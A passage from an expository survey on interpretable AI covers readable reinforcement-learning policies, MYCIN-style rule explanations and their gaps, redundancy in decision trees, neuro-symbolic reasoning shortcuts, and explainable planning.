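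The policy isn't given the 60% itself, so it must respond the same way to every situation with the same ranges. Tracing its questions from the widest ranges therefore produces a decision tree that matches the policy exactly. During training, one network learns which questions to ask, and a helper network, which is given the true values, estimates the returns. A program then writes out the tree, after which neither network is needed. In a small production-planning task, the best version's trees had about four levels of tests, compared with about six for VIPER, at the same reward.

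*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) explains why this enlarged problem is so hard. At the start of each decision, the policy sees the same wide ranges whether the battery is full or nearly empty, and it can't use memory of earlier decisions. Learning a good policy without memory, when the agent sees only part of its situation, is still an open problem. The best such policy may have to choose at random, which an ordinary tree doesn't do.

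They tested the approach on seven toy problems. Each required sorting 16 points into two classes, which a tree with two levels of tests can do perfectly. Neither of two deep reinforcement learning methods consistently found the best tree. An exact version with tables instead of networks always did, so the failures came from the networks' approximations. The deep agents often settled on a tree with no tests at all, because each test brings an immediate penalty and is worthwhile only if the right tests follow.

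Kohler and colleagues found a reliable method for classification, but not for tasks in which actions affect later situations. Tables also quickly become impractical, since ten inputs, nine thresholds and up to five questions per decision could produce as many as 190 billion combinations of ranges. The good results on small tasks in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* are therefore weak evidence that the method would work on larger ones.

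### Programs that drive

A program can do arithmetic and use earlier sensor readings, which an ordinary tree doesn't. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used such programs to drive a simulated racing car. People first write a sketch, a program template with blanks that a search then fills in. The sketch for the car let the program switch between PID controllers under different conditions. A PID controller uses a standard engineering formula to correct an error according to its present size, its recent total and its rate of change.

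One program that the method found sets the accelerator to

3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five such differences) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed),

where the target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the formula gives about 0.08 in the middle and −0.08 elsewhere. A reader can see that the car tries to go faster in the middle, but not why the last factor is 48.79.

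To find such programs, Verma and colleagues first trained a network, then searched for programs whose outputs were similar to the network's. They collected further examples much as DAGGER does and stopped when the reward no longer improved. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) classes the method as imitation learning, so it is closer to VIPER than to SYMPOL. Without the network, the best program took twice as long per lap on the easier track, and on the harder one the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could finish the race. Without the sketch, the search failed on both tracks.

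The finished programs were 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. But they completed four tracks they had never seen, while the network crashed on all four. When two important sensors failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing and the network drove 21. The sketch probably accounts for some of this robustness, since it contains engineers' knowledge of how to control a car. Slower driving may have helped too. A network trained with a reward for caution might have done better on new tracks.

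Readable programs can resemble neural networks. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents readable programs that choose between rules for ordering jobs. One line gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if a weighted sum of five measurements, plus 1, is above zero. The weights include 1.20 for the number of available operations and −1.84 for how much the operation times vary. A single neuron with a threshold does the same calculation. People can read the program because it has only a few such lines and every input has a name.

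### Rules with weights

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, a method that builds policies from logical rules. For example, one rule moves the agent right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. NUDGE starts with simple rules and adds one condition at a time, scoring each rule by how well it recommends the actions a trained network would take. It then gives weights to the rules it keeps and adjusts the weights to increase reward, using a network to estimate the returns.

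People can edit a readable policy without retraining it. In one game, a fish has to eat smaller fish and avoid bigger ones. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that colour mattered instead of size, and replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in the policy's rules. The edited agent scored 3.26 in the changed game, while a network trained on the original game scored −0.37.

The rules alone don't explain how well the agent plays, however, because its success also depends on their weights. In a game with keys and treasure chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but equal weights, it scored 0.51, about the same as random moves (0.57). Some of the clarity also came from the researchers, who gave the rules' actions names such as "right, to key". For the two Atari games they tested, experts supplied the rules.

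### Where the inputs come from

All these policies start from inputs that already mean something to people:

| Method | Readable form | Role of a network | Inputs in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | tree | none | features of a finite list of states |
| SYMPOL | tree | estimates returns during training | positions, speeds or grid squares |
| Iterative bounding | tree | learns the questions, then gives way to the tree | features such as positions |
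| Verma and colleagues | program | guides the search | 29 car sensors |
| NUDGE | weighted rules | guides the search and estimates returns | a list of objects and their properties |

A robot with a camera first needs a detector, usually another neural network, to find the objects. The rule "stop if a pedestrian is within 5 metres" explains why the robot stopped, but not why the detector classified a poster as a pedestrian.

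A concept bottleneck splits a system into two parts. The first computes a list of quantities that people have chosen and named, such as "wet road", and the second makes the decision from that list alone. The list explains the decision only if the numbers mean what their names suggest. They may also carry information that their names don't describe, a problem called leakage.

Suppose the robot's image network gives "wet road" a probability of 0.90 on wet, flat roads and 0.99 on wet hills. If the robot turns back whenever the probability is above 0.95, it avoids wet hills, although the rule seems to be about the network's certainty that the road is wet. Training the network and the rule together for reward encourages this, because extra information in the probabilities can increase the reward. Rounding the probabilities to yes or no removes that information in this example, but if hills matter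 and the list doesn't include them, the robot will then make worse decisions.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies the idea to Atari games. Its agents, called SCoBots, pass information through several bottlenecks made up of concepts such as the distance between two objects, and they extract these concepts separately from choosing the action. They performed competitively on every game tested. Their readable decisions also revealed that the Pong agent was unexpectedly relying on the height difference between its own paddle and the opponent's instead of following the ball. This is probably because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide to where the ball will be.

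The researchers checked this reading by testing agents in a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still played. INTERPRETER's program had contained a similar test, but the program was only a copy of the network that played. With SCoBots, the decision passes through the named concepts. A designer can also delete the opponent's position from the list and retrain the agent so that it can't rely on that position directly.

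### Does accuracy have to suffer?

Rudin argues that making a model readable usually doesn't reduce its accuracy, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. With well-prepared columns, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network or a large collection of trees. The three rules that matched COMPAS are an example.

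Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. Whether someone will be arrested again depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody recorded, so no model can predict it very well, and many different models do about equally well. If there are enough good models, at least one of them is probably simple.

This argument is less convincing for tasks with little noise and a lot of structure. People nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, but the accurate models found so far are large. Single pixels also mean little on their own, so a short list of rules about them can't identify what a picture shows. For images, Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. These are easier to follow than other networks, but they are not short sets of rules. No one has found a short set of rules for holding a conversation either.

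The results for policies are mixed. Kohler, Akrour and Preux cite a policy found in 2021 that balances a pole on a cart using only 10 × the pole's angle + its rate of turning. But SYMPOL's tree couldn't land a spacecraft, and the racing program was slower than the network. Long tasks are especially hard because a small mistake can lead to a situation that the policy's few rules don't cover.

A good readable model may exist but be hard to find. Xiong and colleagues note that Rudin considers the search for small logical models, such as trees, the greatest challenge in the field. When there are many good models, a small tree is more likely to be among them, but that doesn't make it any faster to find.

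In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy and colleagues call on researchers to design neural networks that are themselves interpretable. They reject explaining black boxes after the fact, because different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision, and they also reject a return to traditional models. They want explanations to be accurate, consistent, available in real time, understandable, and useful for deciding what to do. Weight-sparse language models are one attempt at an interpretable design.

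### Measuring readability without readers

What is lost by making a policy readable also depends on how readability is measured. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures that need no human readers. The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it. Both are meant to approximate simulatability in Lipton's sense.

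The researchers first rewrote every policy as plain Python with each multiplication and comparison written out, which they called "unfolding". Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when one was far larger than another, because ready-made software hid the individual operations.

One unfolded policy drives a car with a weak engine up a hill. It computes a score for each of three actions from the car's position and speed. The score for pushing left, for example, is 0.969 × position − 30.83 × speed + 0.575. At position −0.5, the policy pushes right if the speed is 0.01 and left if it is −0.03. That is, it pushes the car in the direction the car is already moving. A reader has to work through several sums to discover this, whereas it is the main rule in SYMPOL's tree for a version of the same task.

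Kohler and colleagues compared four types of policy: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests can combine inputs, and small networks with two layers of 2 to 16 neurons each. They made about 40,000 policies by copying trained networks, and tested them on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by running time. When it was measured by program size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, because the tree's program also includes the branches that a given decision doesn't use.

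No type of policy gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. A small network was best for landing a spacecraft and a tree was best for Pong, whichever measurement was used. The landing result makes sense because landing depends on combinations of position and speed, which a neuron can add up in one step. In the submarine game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe the screen, no policy of any type reached the target score.

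Readability didn't always reduce the reward. In the spacecraft-landing task, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. But all the policies were copies of other policies, so a type of policy that did badly might do better if trained directly for reward.

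The measurements also do not account for what the inputs mean. Renaming "battery" to "x" would make a program shorter but harder to understand. The measurements are more useful for comparing programs that use the same inputs than for deciding whether a person could follow any of them.

### Trees that are too long to read

Ringer and Tokic (2026) argue in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that a policy in explicit form may still be too large to understand. They copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 endpoints and then cut the trees down step by step. Their best method counts how often the agent uses each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, and runs the agent again. If the reward falls too far, the method restores those parts.

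These are some of the results for a spacecraft with continuous controls, where 200 again counts as solved:

| Endpoints | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 endpoints did better than the one with 126, and removing one endpoint from it lowered the score by 38 points. Scores varied so much between runs that some of these differences may be luck. Still, most of the original tree seems to have been unnecessary. But for two simulated walking and running robots, even trees with 1,024 endpoints got only about half as much reward as the networks, so there was little room to give up more reward by pruning.

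Removing rarely used parts is also risky. The delivery robot might use its test for a nearly empty battery once in a thousand trips. If the battery never runs low while the program is checking the reward, the program removes the test as useless. The shorter tree is easier to read, but the robot may now run out of power on the road. Ringer and Tokic's method checks the reward because they recognise that some rarely used parts are essential, but the check can only catch problems that occur during the runs.

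### Policies written by language models

A language model can write a readable policy directly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a growing body of such work. One example it gives is *Code as Policies* (2023), in which a language model wrote Python programs that control robots by combining ready-made movements with "if" conditions.

In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs that play Atari games. After each attempt, the model revised the code using written feedback and a record of what the program had done. The programs performed competitively with deep reinforcement learning and needed much less training time and far fewer interactions with the game.

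Language models are less good at choosing the numbers in a controller. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that when the model has to choose them, the search is inefficient and the controller often performs poorly. In that study, the language model therefore writes the program's structure and a numerical search tunes its values. This is similar to how Verma and colleagues filled in the blanks in their sketches, except that nobody has to write the sketch.

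A language model is itself a network that nobody can fully explain, but this matters less once the program is finished, because the program makes the decisions. An engineer can check its code without knowing why the model wrote it. The model's description of the code can still be wrong. For example, a comment might describe a test as saving battery when the test only checks distance. *Scheduling That Speaks*, which uses a language model to describe its programs in plain English, suggests automatically checking that the description mentions only concepts that occur in the program and gets the direction of each effect right. This would catch the false comment about the battery, but not an invented reason for why a rule works.

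Readable code may also depend on parts that are hard to explain. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes robot programs that call other software and choose between branches based on what the robot perceives. "If the door is open, go through" is easy to read, but a neural network may determine whether the door is open. In some newer systems, a language model keeps writing and running new code while the robot works, so an engineer can read each program, but the model determines which program comes next.

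## Do logic-based systems explain themselves?

A logic-based system can list the facts and rules it used to reach a conclusion. For the delivery robot with 40% charge and 4 km to go, the list would show that the trip uses 32%, leaving 8%, which is below the 10% reserve, so the robot recharges. The argument that such systems explain themselves rests on these lists. Because they contain the steps that produced the answer, nobody has to train a surrogate or score the inputs.

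### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections and could display its reasoning on request. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN started from a goal, such as identifying the organism in a blood sample, and looked for rules that could conclude something about it. Each condition in such a rule became a new goal, which MYCIN settled by trying more rules or by asking the doctor. It kept a "history tree" of all its goals, with the rules tried for each and the reason any rule failed.

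In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed Rule 37, with its conditions divided into those already established and those still open. The established conditions were that the organism was gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. The open condition was that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. If that was also true, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

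The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN explained the next goal up. It was trying to establish the organism's family because Rule 3 used the family to identify the organism. The doctor then asked HOW MYCIN had established the condition about oxygen. MYCIN cited Rule 27, which had given a strength of 0.8 to growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 to growth only without it. Finally, the doctor asked HOW about the staining test, and MYCIN replied that the doctor had given the result in answer to question 11.

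WHY therefore moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. Programmers built all the rules from about 60 basic parts and wrote an English template for each part, so MYCIN could put new rules into English without new descriptions. The tree also helps with questions about what did not happen. If a doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out an organism, a program can find the rules that would have identified it and show which conditions failed.

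MYCIN's explanations are faithful in a way that LIME's and VIPER's are not, because they show the rules that MYCIN ran. But a doctor can't learn from them why Rule 37 is correct.

### Reasons that the rules leave out

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, discovered how much its rules left out when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this reason. A doctor needs to know it to decide whether to break the rule in an unusual case, such as a child whose infection could be fatal.

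MYCIN's strategy was also hard to see. One rule about meningitis, an infection around the brain, requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition comes first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, but read as logic, the rule seems to give age a role in the diagnosis. The order of the rules had even less medical meaning. Whether MYCIN considered alcoholism or steroids first depended on which rule had the lower number, and the rules were numbered in the order people had entered them.

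In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout found a similar gap in other advice programs. He observed that translating a program or a record of its steps into English can tell people what the program did, but usually not why that was reasonable. The programmer needs the reasons only while writing the program, so they don't appear in the code.

The natural remedy is to write down the missing knowledge. Clancey and colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stores its strategy separately from its medical facts. One strategic rule is to investigate any unusual causes of a disease after the common ones. For bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up which causes are labelled "unusual" and investigates them in turn. Because this rule controls the questions NEOMYCIN asks, citing it gives a faithful answer to "Why are you asking this now?".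 Swartout's XPLAIN went further by generating the advice program from stated medical facts and principles and recording how it derived each piece of code.

So the omissions were a fault of MYCIN's rules, not of logic in general. To repair them, Clancey's group had to spend many hours with the original authors working out what the rules were for. Somebody also has to decide where an explanation stops, since the reasons for the tetracycline rule can continue from teeth to bones to chemical bonds.

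Adding a justification for each rule can also bring back the problem of faithfulness. If the program never uses the sentence about teeth to make a decision, the sentence can be wrong without changing any output. Clancey mentions that medical students used to remember low sugar in the fluid around the brain as a sign of bacterial meningitis by thinking that the bacteria eat the sugar. Research has discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful. A rule system that gave this explanation would make good diagnoses and give a false reason for them.

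### English names for symbols

Even a complete set of rules may seem clearer than it is because people read the names in it as ordinary words. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this criticism in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He argued that programmers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assume what they still have to show. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands something. He also spent several pages on the label "is a", which programmers use to link concepts in networks of facts, as Ireson-Paine notes. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) finds the same habit in current AI research, including in tests named after the human skills that their designers hope they measure.

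Under MYCIN's Rule 9, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*. Replacing the names with neutral ones, as McDermott advises, gives "If P7 is V2 and P9 is V5, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that P1 is V31." The inference program would treat both versions identically. Most of what a reader understands about bacteria from the first version comes from their own knowledge. Clancey points out that MYCIN's rules did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

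The names in MYCIN had meaning because doctors connected them to actual bacteria. A doctor looked at the staining test and entered the result, and a doctor acted on the conclusion, so a rule that used "gram-negative" could be true or false of patients. The label "UNDERSTAND" has no such connection, since nobody can check the loop it names against a sample.

Even sensible names can stop matching how a system uses them. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of an infection and a sample free of contamination. MYCIN's conclusions could still be right, because the rules used the symbol consistently enough, but a reader who relied on the word could misunderstand them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) regretted labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", because it was more accurately the team's representation of what certain doctors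 knew. Clancey had also come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on the practices of the people who use it.

### Conditions that make no difference

Decision trees are simple rule systems, since each path from the top to an endpoint is an if-then rule. Suppose the robot first tests whether it is raining and then, on both branches, whether the battery is at least 50%:

| Raining? | Battery at least 50%? | Decision |
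|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | drive on |
| yes | no | recharge |
| no | yes | drive on |
| no | no | recharge |

On a dry day with 60% charge, the path is "it is not raining and the battery is at least 50%". This correctly records the tests the robot made, but it suggests that rain matters, when the battery level alone determines the decision.

An engineer could repair this tree by deleting the rain test, but even the smallest possible tree can have the same problem. Suppose the robot should go back if its battery is low or a storm is coming. The smallest tree tests the battery first and, if it isn't low, tests for a storm. When the robot goes back because of a storm, the path is "the battery is not low and a storm is coming", although the storm is sufficient by itself. With ten separate reasons for going back, the longest path to that decision contains ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary.

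Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that there is no limit to how many unnecessary conditions a path through a decision tree can have. They also found such conditions almost everywhere they looked, including in trees printed in textbooks and research papers, trees produced by several learning programs, and trees that an algorithm had proved to be the best possible. They warn that extra conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that decide a diagnosis.

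They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They also provide a remedy, a program that goes through the conditions on a path one at a time and checks whether ignoring each one could lead to an endpoint with a different answer. If not, it deletes the condition. This takes negligible time. The result is a sufficient reason from which nothing more can be removed, though not necessarily the smallest one.

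Whether the full path or the shortened reason is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer looking for a faulty rain sensor needs the full path because it shows that the robot consulted the sensor. A customer who wants to know why the parcel is late only needs to know about the storm.

Sets of rules that apply in no fixed order have a worse problem, because two rules may apply to the same case and contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives an example. One rule gives the answer 1 for anyone who has a salary, is older than 10, wears blue, weighs more than 80 and doesn't have a size of exactly 140. Another gives the answer 0 for anyone with a size above 120 and a weight below 85. Both rules apply to a salaried 30-year-old in blue with a size of 130 and a weight of 82.

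Some extra procedure then has to choose between them. If it chooses the first, quoting that rule as the reason is misleading, because the rule's conditions don't guarantee the answer. The rule also needlessly checks that the person is over 10, since everyone with a salary in this example is at least 18.

Siala and colleagues found that widely used programs for learning rules produce rule sets with conflicts or needless conditions. When a set has no conflicts, a person can find a guaranteed reason by hand, since any rule that applies provides one. Putting the rules in a fixed order prevents conflicts, but then each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed. Finding a minimal sufficient reason in such a list is NP-hard, so although a reader can easily find the rule that applied, they can't in general work out by hand which of the earlier failures mattered.

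### A proof of 200 terabytes

A derivation can be far too long to read even when every step is simple and necessary. For example, Pythagorean triples are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no triple has only one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

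For 7,824, the evidence is a list of colours that anyone can check against the triples. For 7,825, a proof has to exclude about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings. The program did this by splitting the problem into about a million smaller ones and deriving a contradiction from each. The full proof took up 200 terabytes. A person reading one 2,000-character page a minute would need about 190,000 years to read it.

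A computer can check the proof with a much simpler program than the one that found it, so people have very good reason to believe the result, but they learn little from it about why the limit is 7,825. Lipton's standard of simulatability requires that a person be able to work through the steps in a reasonable time, and by that standard this proof is as opaque as a large neural network.

Very long proofs are not typical of logic-based systems. MYCIN's conclusions usually depended on a handful of rules, and the robot's derivation takes three lines. The triples proof is long because of the problem and the known methods of solving it, and a neural network that only output "no" would explain even less. Still, the triples proof refutes the claim that a system is understandable whenever its steps are, so anyone assessing a system also has to check how long its derivations are.

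### Explanations with a guarantee

Logic also lets a program prove that some of the inputs are a sufficient reason for a system's answer, even if the system is hard to read. The program uses a solver to search for a case in which those inputs keep their values but the answer changes. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the explanation is guaranteed to be correct. LIME and SHAP, by contrast, only sample some of the cases or estimate averages.

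The same method works for some neural networks, because ReLU neurons follow linear formulas that a solver can handle. One example is the robot's two-neuron controller at 70% charge and a 1 km trip. Its score starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 for each percentage point of charge below 60% and by 1 for each kilometre beyond 2. In this example, an engineer only cares about charges from 50% to 90% and trips of up to 6 km.

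If the distance stays at 1 km, the lowest possible score is 3 − 1 = 2, at 50% charge, so the robot always drives on. If the charge stays at 70% instead, a 6 km trip gives 3 − 4 = −1 and the robot recharges. Within this range, the short distance is therefore a sufficient reason for driving on, and the charge is not. If the charge could fall to zero, the score at 1 km could be 3 − 6 = −3, and a sufficient reason would have to include both distance and charge. An exact explanation holds only for the chosen range, so a reader needs to know that range.

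In *VeriX* (2023), Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett produced guaranteed explanations of this kind for networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The guarantees hold only for limited changes to the pixels. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, for which exact solvers are far too slow.

A guarantee also depends on which inputs count as possible. Siala and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs include whether a person has a job and whether they earn more than 50,000. If the program lacks the rule that unemployed people can't have such a salary, it may include "has a job" in a reason that already includes the salary. The explanation is then still correct, but longer than it needs to be.

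Some popular methods produce short rules without such proofs. Anchors, for example, looks for conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer. Siala and colleagues found that two of its rules for the same model can apply to the same case and predict different answers, so at least one of them must be wrong about that case.

### When a network supplies the symbols

MYCIN got its facts from doctors, but a system with a camera has to get them from a neural network. Researchers often train such a network together with fixed rules, using only the final answers as labels. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the system applies its rules perfectly but its symbols mean something different from their names.

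Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. The training data contain only pictures of 2 and 3, labelled with the sum 5, and pictures of 2 and 4, labelled with the sum 6. The individual digits are not labelled. The network could learn to read 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 5, and both sums would still be right, since 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 5 = 6. For pictures of 2 and 3, the system would display a valid derivation, "1 + 4 = 5". The mistake would show only when someone combined 3 with 4 and got 9 instead of 7.

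Mistaken symbols can be dangerous when another program uses them for a new purpose. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), Emanuele Marconato and colleagues discuss a car whose rule is to stop for pedestrians and red lights. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers install the same network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

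A related weakness of concept bottlenecks is that a number labeled "wet road" can also carry information about hills. Rounding the numbers to yes or no doesn't fix a reasoning shortcut, because the network has confidently learned the wrong meaning.

More varied training data can sometimes prevent reasoning shortcuts. If the digit network also has to give 7 for pictures of 3 and 4, only the correct readings satisfy all three sums. Labelling a single picture as 2 would also be enough, because the other readings follow by subtraction. For real tasks, it is rarely this easy to tell whether the rules and the data leave only one solution. Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies and concluded that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to deal with.

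The derivation these systems display is faithful to the steps after the network, whereas a saliency map isn't guaranteed to be faithful to the computation it is meant to explain. The network must still be tested on pictures with known correct symbols to check whether it applies the symbol "pedestrian" to pedestrians.

### Would a rule system as capable as a network be readable?

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine, while a modern language model can discuss medicine, law and cooking, and write programs. Any difference in their readability may therefore be due more to the size of their tasks than to the use of logic or a neural network.

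Cyc is the best-known attempt to build a general rule system by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to write down common sense in logic, and it grew to contain tens of millions of statements. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus present its ability to show the steps behind an answer as a major advantage over language models. Each answer may need only a few of Cyc's statements, but nobody could read them all. At ten seconds each, ten million would take more than nine years of eight-hour days.

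Cyc never came close to a modern language model's range, so we can't tell from it what an equally capable rule system would look like. Darwiche, who is sympathetic to explicit models, notes that they are generally considered to have failed at machine translation. They might have failed because people can't write down enough rules, or because no readable set of rules would be good enough.

In the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), 1a3orn defends neural networks against the complaint that they are nothing but huge tables of unintelligible numbers. 1a3orn argues that their opacity has little to do with deep learning and that an equally capable but more readable alternative is probably impossible. On this view, a system that recognises cats or continues a conversation has to contain a great many details, which would be just as hard to survey if written as rules.

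A year earlier, John Wentworth had made a similar argument about names in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A small diagram with boxes called "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet pavement" is easy to follow, but without the labels and with millions of boxes, it would be as mysterious as a neural network. This is McDermott's objection applied to systems that learn. People can name the parts they write, but a program that learns millions of rules from data would also have to create most of its symbols, and somebody would have to work out what they meant.

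Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, use the example of science to reach a similar conclusion. They accept that some early symbolic systems were close to ideally explainable. But they expect a complete theory of cancer to be at least as mathematical as modern physics, so doctors without special training would find it opaque even if it were entirely correct.

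These arguments are plausible, but they don't show that the form of a system makes no difference. A specialist can look up one equation in a physics book, see what follows from it and correct a mistake without rewriting the rest. Unlabelled rules would allow some of this too, because an engineer could see which rules a conclusion depended on. In an ordinary network, a single weight may affect nearly every output. The cancer theory would also be readable to somebody, unlike a printout of a large network's weights.

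The dispute therefore depends largely on how many rules a capable rule system would use to make one decision. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons to predict one token with a small loss in quality. A rule system that did the same with thirty rules would be much easier to follow, even if it stored a hundred million others. If it needed 286,000 rules, printing them would help no more than printing the neurons. Nobody has built a rule system that can do this task, so neither side knows the number yet.

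## Do model-based systems explain themselves?

An explicit model describes how the world responds to actions, so a program can use it to predict the result of any action, including one the system didn't take. For a 4 km trip at 40% charge, the delivery robot's model predicts that 8% will be left if the robot drives on and 68% if it recharges first.

### Planning with explicit actions

In automated planning, people describe a problem by its possible states, the available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the system can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

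For the delivery robot, "drive to the customer" could have the precondition that the battery percentage is at least 8 × the distance in kilometres + 10. Its effects are that the robot is at the customer's door and has used 8% of its battery per kilometre. "Recharge" requires the robot to be at its depot and fills the battery. With 40% charge and 4 km to go, driving requires 42%, so the shortest plan is to recharge and then drive. The action descriptions also contain the reason for recharging, which is to satisfy the precondition for driving.

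*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues that planning suits explanation because the model is separate from the search program. It cites Drew McDermott's maxim that planning models should contain "axioms, not advice". The model describes what the actions do, and the planner determines when to use them. Someone who knows a robot can therefore check its model without knowing how the planner works.

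A planner may choose an action for its effect much later. In one electricity network, a planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. This kept the network within its thermal limits at the evening peak, when the load would have been too high for any reconfiguration. An engineer watching the transformer could not have guessed the reason for the reversal, but the plan connects it to the evening peak.

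An explicit plan also helps when something unexpected happens. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle on an inspection tour. Its software kept a list of the facts the rest of the plan depended on. At time 215, the vehicle observed that no passage connected two points on its route. The software could then report which fact had changed and that the move scheduled for time 401 would fail, so the vehicle needed a new plan well before then.

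### Asking "why not B?"

People who ask why a system did something often have an alternative in mind. To answer them, Fox and colleagues propose forcing the planner to include the alternative, letting it replan the rest, and comparing the new plan with the original.

In an example from Fox and colleagues, two rovers have to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, take a photograph, and send back the results. The planner's solution takes 53 time units, and Rover 0 collects the rock. A user asks why Rover 1 doesn't do it. The researchers removed Rover 0's rock-sampling action from the model, and the planner then needed 63 time units, so the answer is that using Rover 1 would make the mission ten units longer.

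They admit that this is not very satisfying, because Rover 1 does everything in the new plan and the user may wonder why. When they required the plan to use Rover 0 at least once, the planner sent it on a pointless drive and left the rest unchanged. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without collecting the rock, the planner found no plan at all. None of these answers included the real reason, which was in the problem description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 carries a suitable camera, so collecting the rock is the only job Rover 0 can do.

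The planner can also comply with the user's suggestion in a useless way. If a user asks why the robot doesn't drive off immediately, the planner might have it drive 100 metres, then drive back to recharge. The user would learn only from the comparison that this plan is 200 metres longer. Forbidding a return to the earlier state doesn't fully solve the problem, because the planner may rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

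*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats each question of this kind as an extra constraint on the planning problem, so a user can keep adding constraints until the comparison answers the question they meant to ask. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) adds that the comparison should use the planner and model the user already relies on, because people doing safety-critical work would not accept an explanation from a different planner or model. Using the same planner and model avoids the main weakness of surrogate models. But many planners don't guarantee the best plan. If such a planner finds a worse plan for B, the comparison can't rule out that the planner missed a better one.

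### Correcting the user's model

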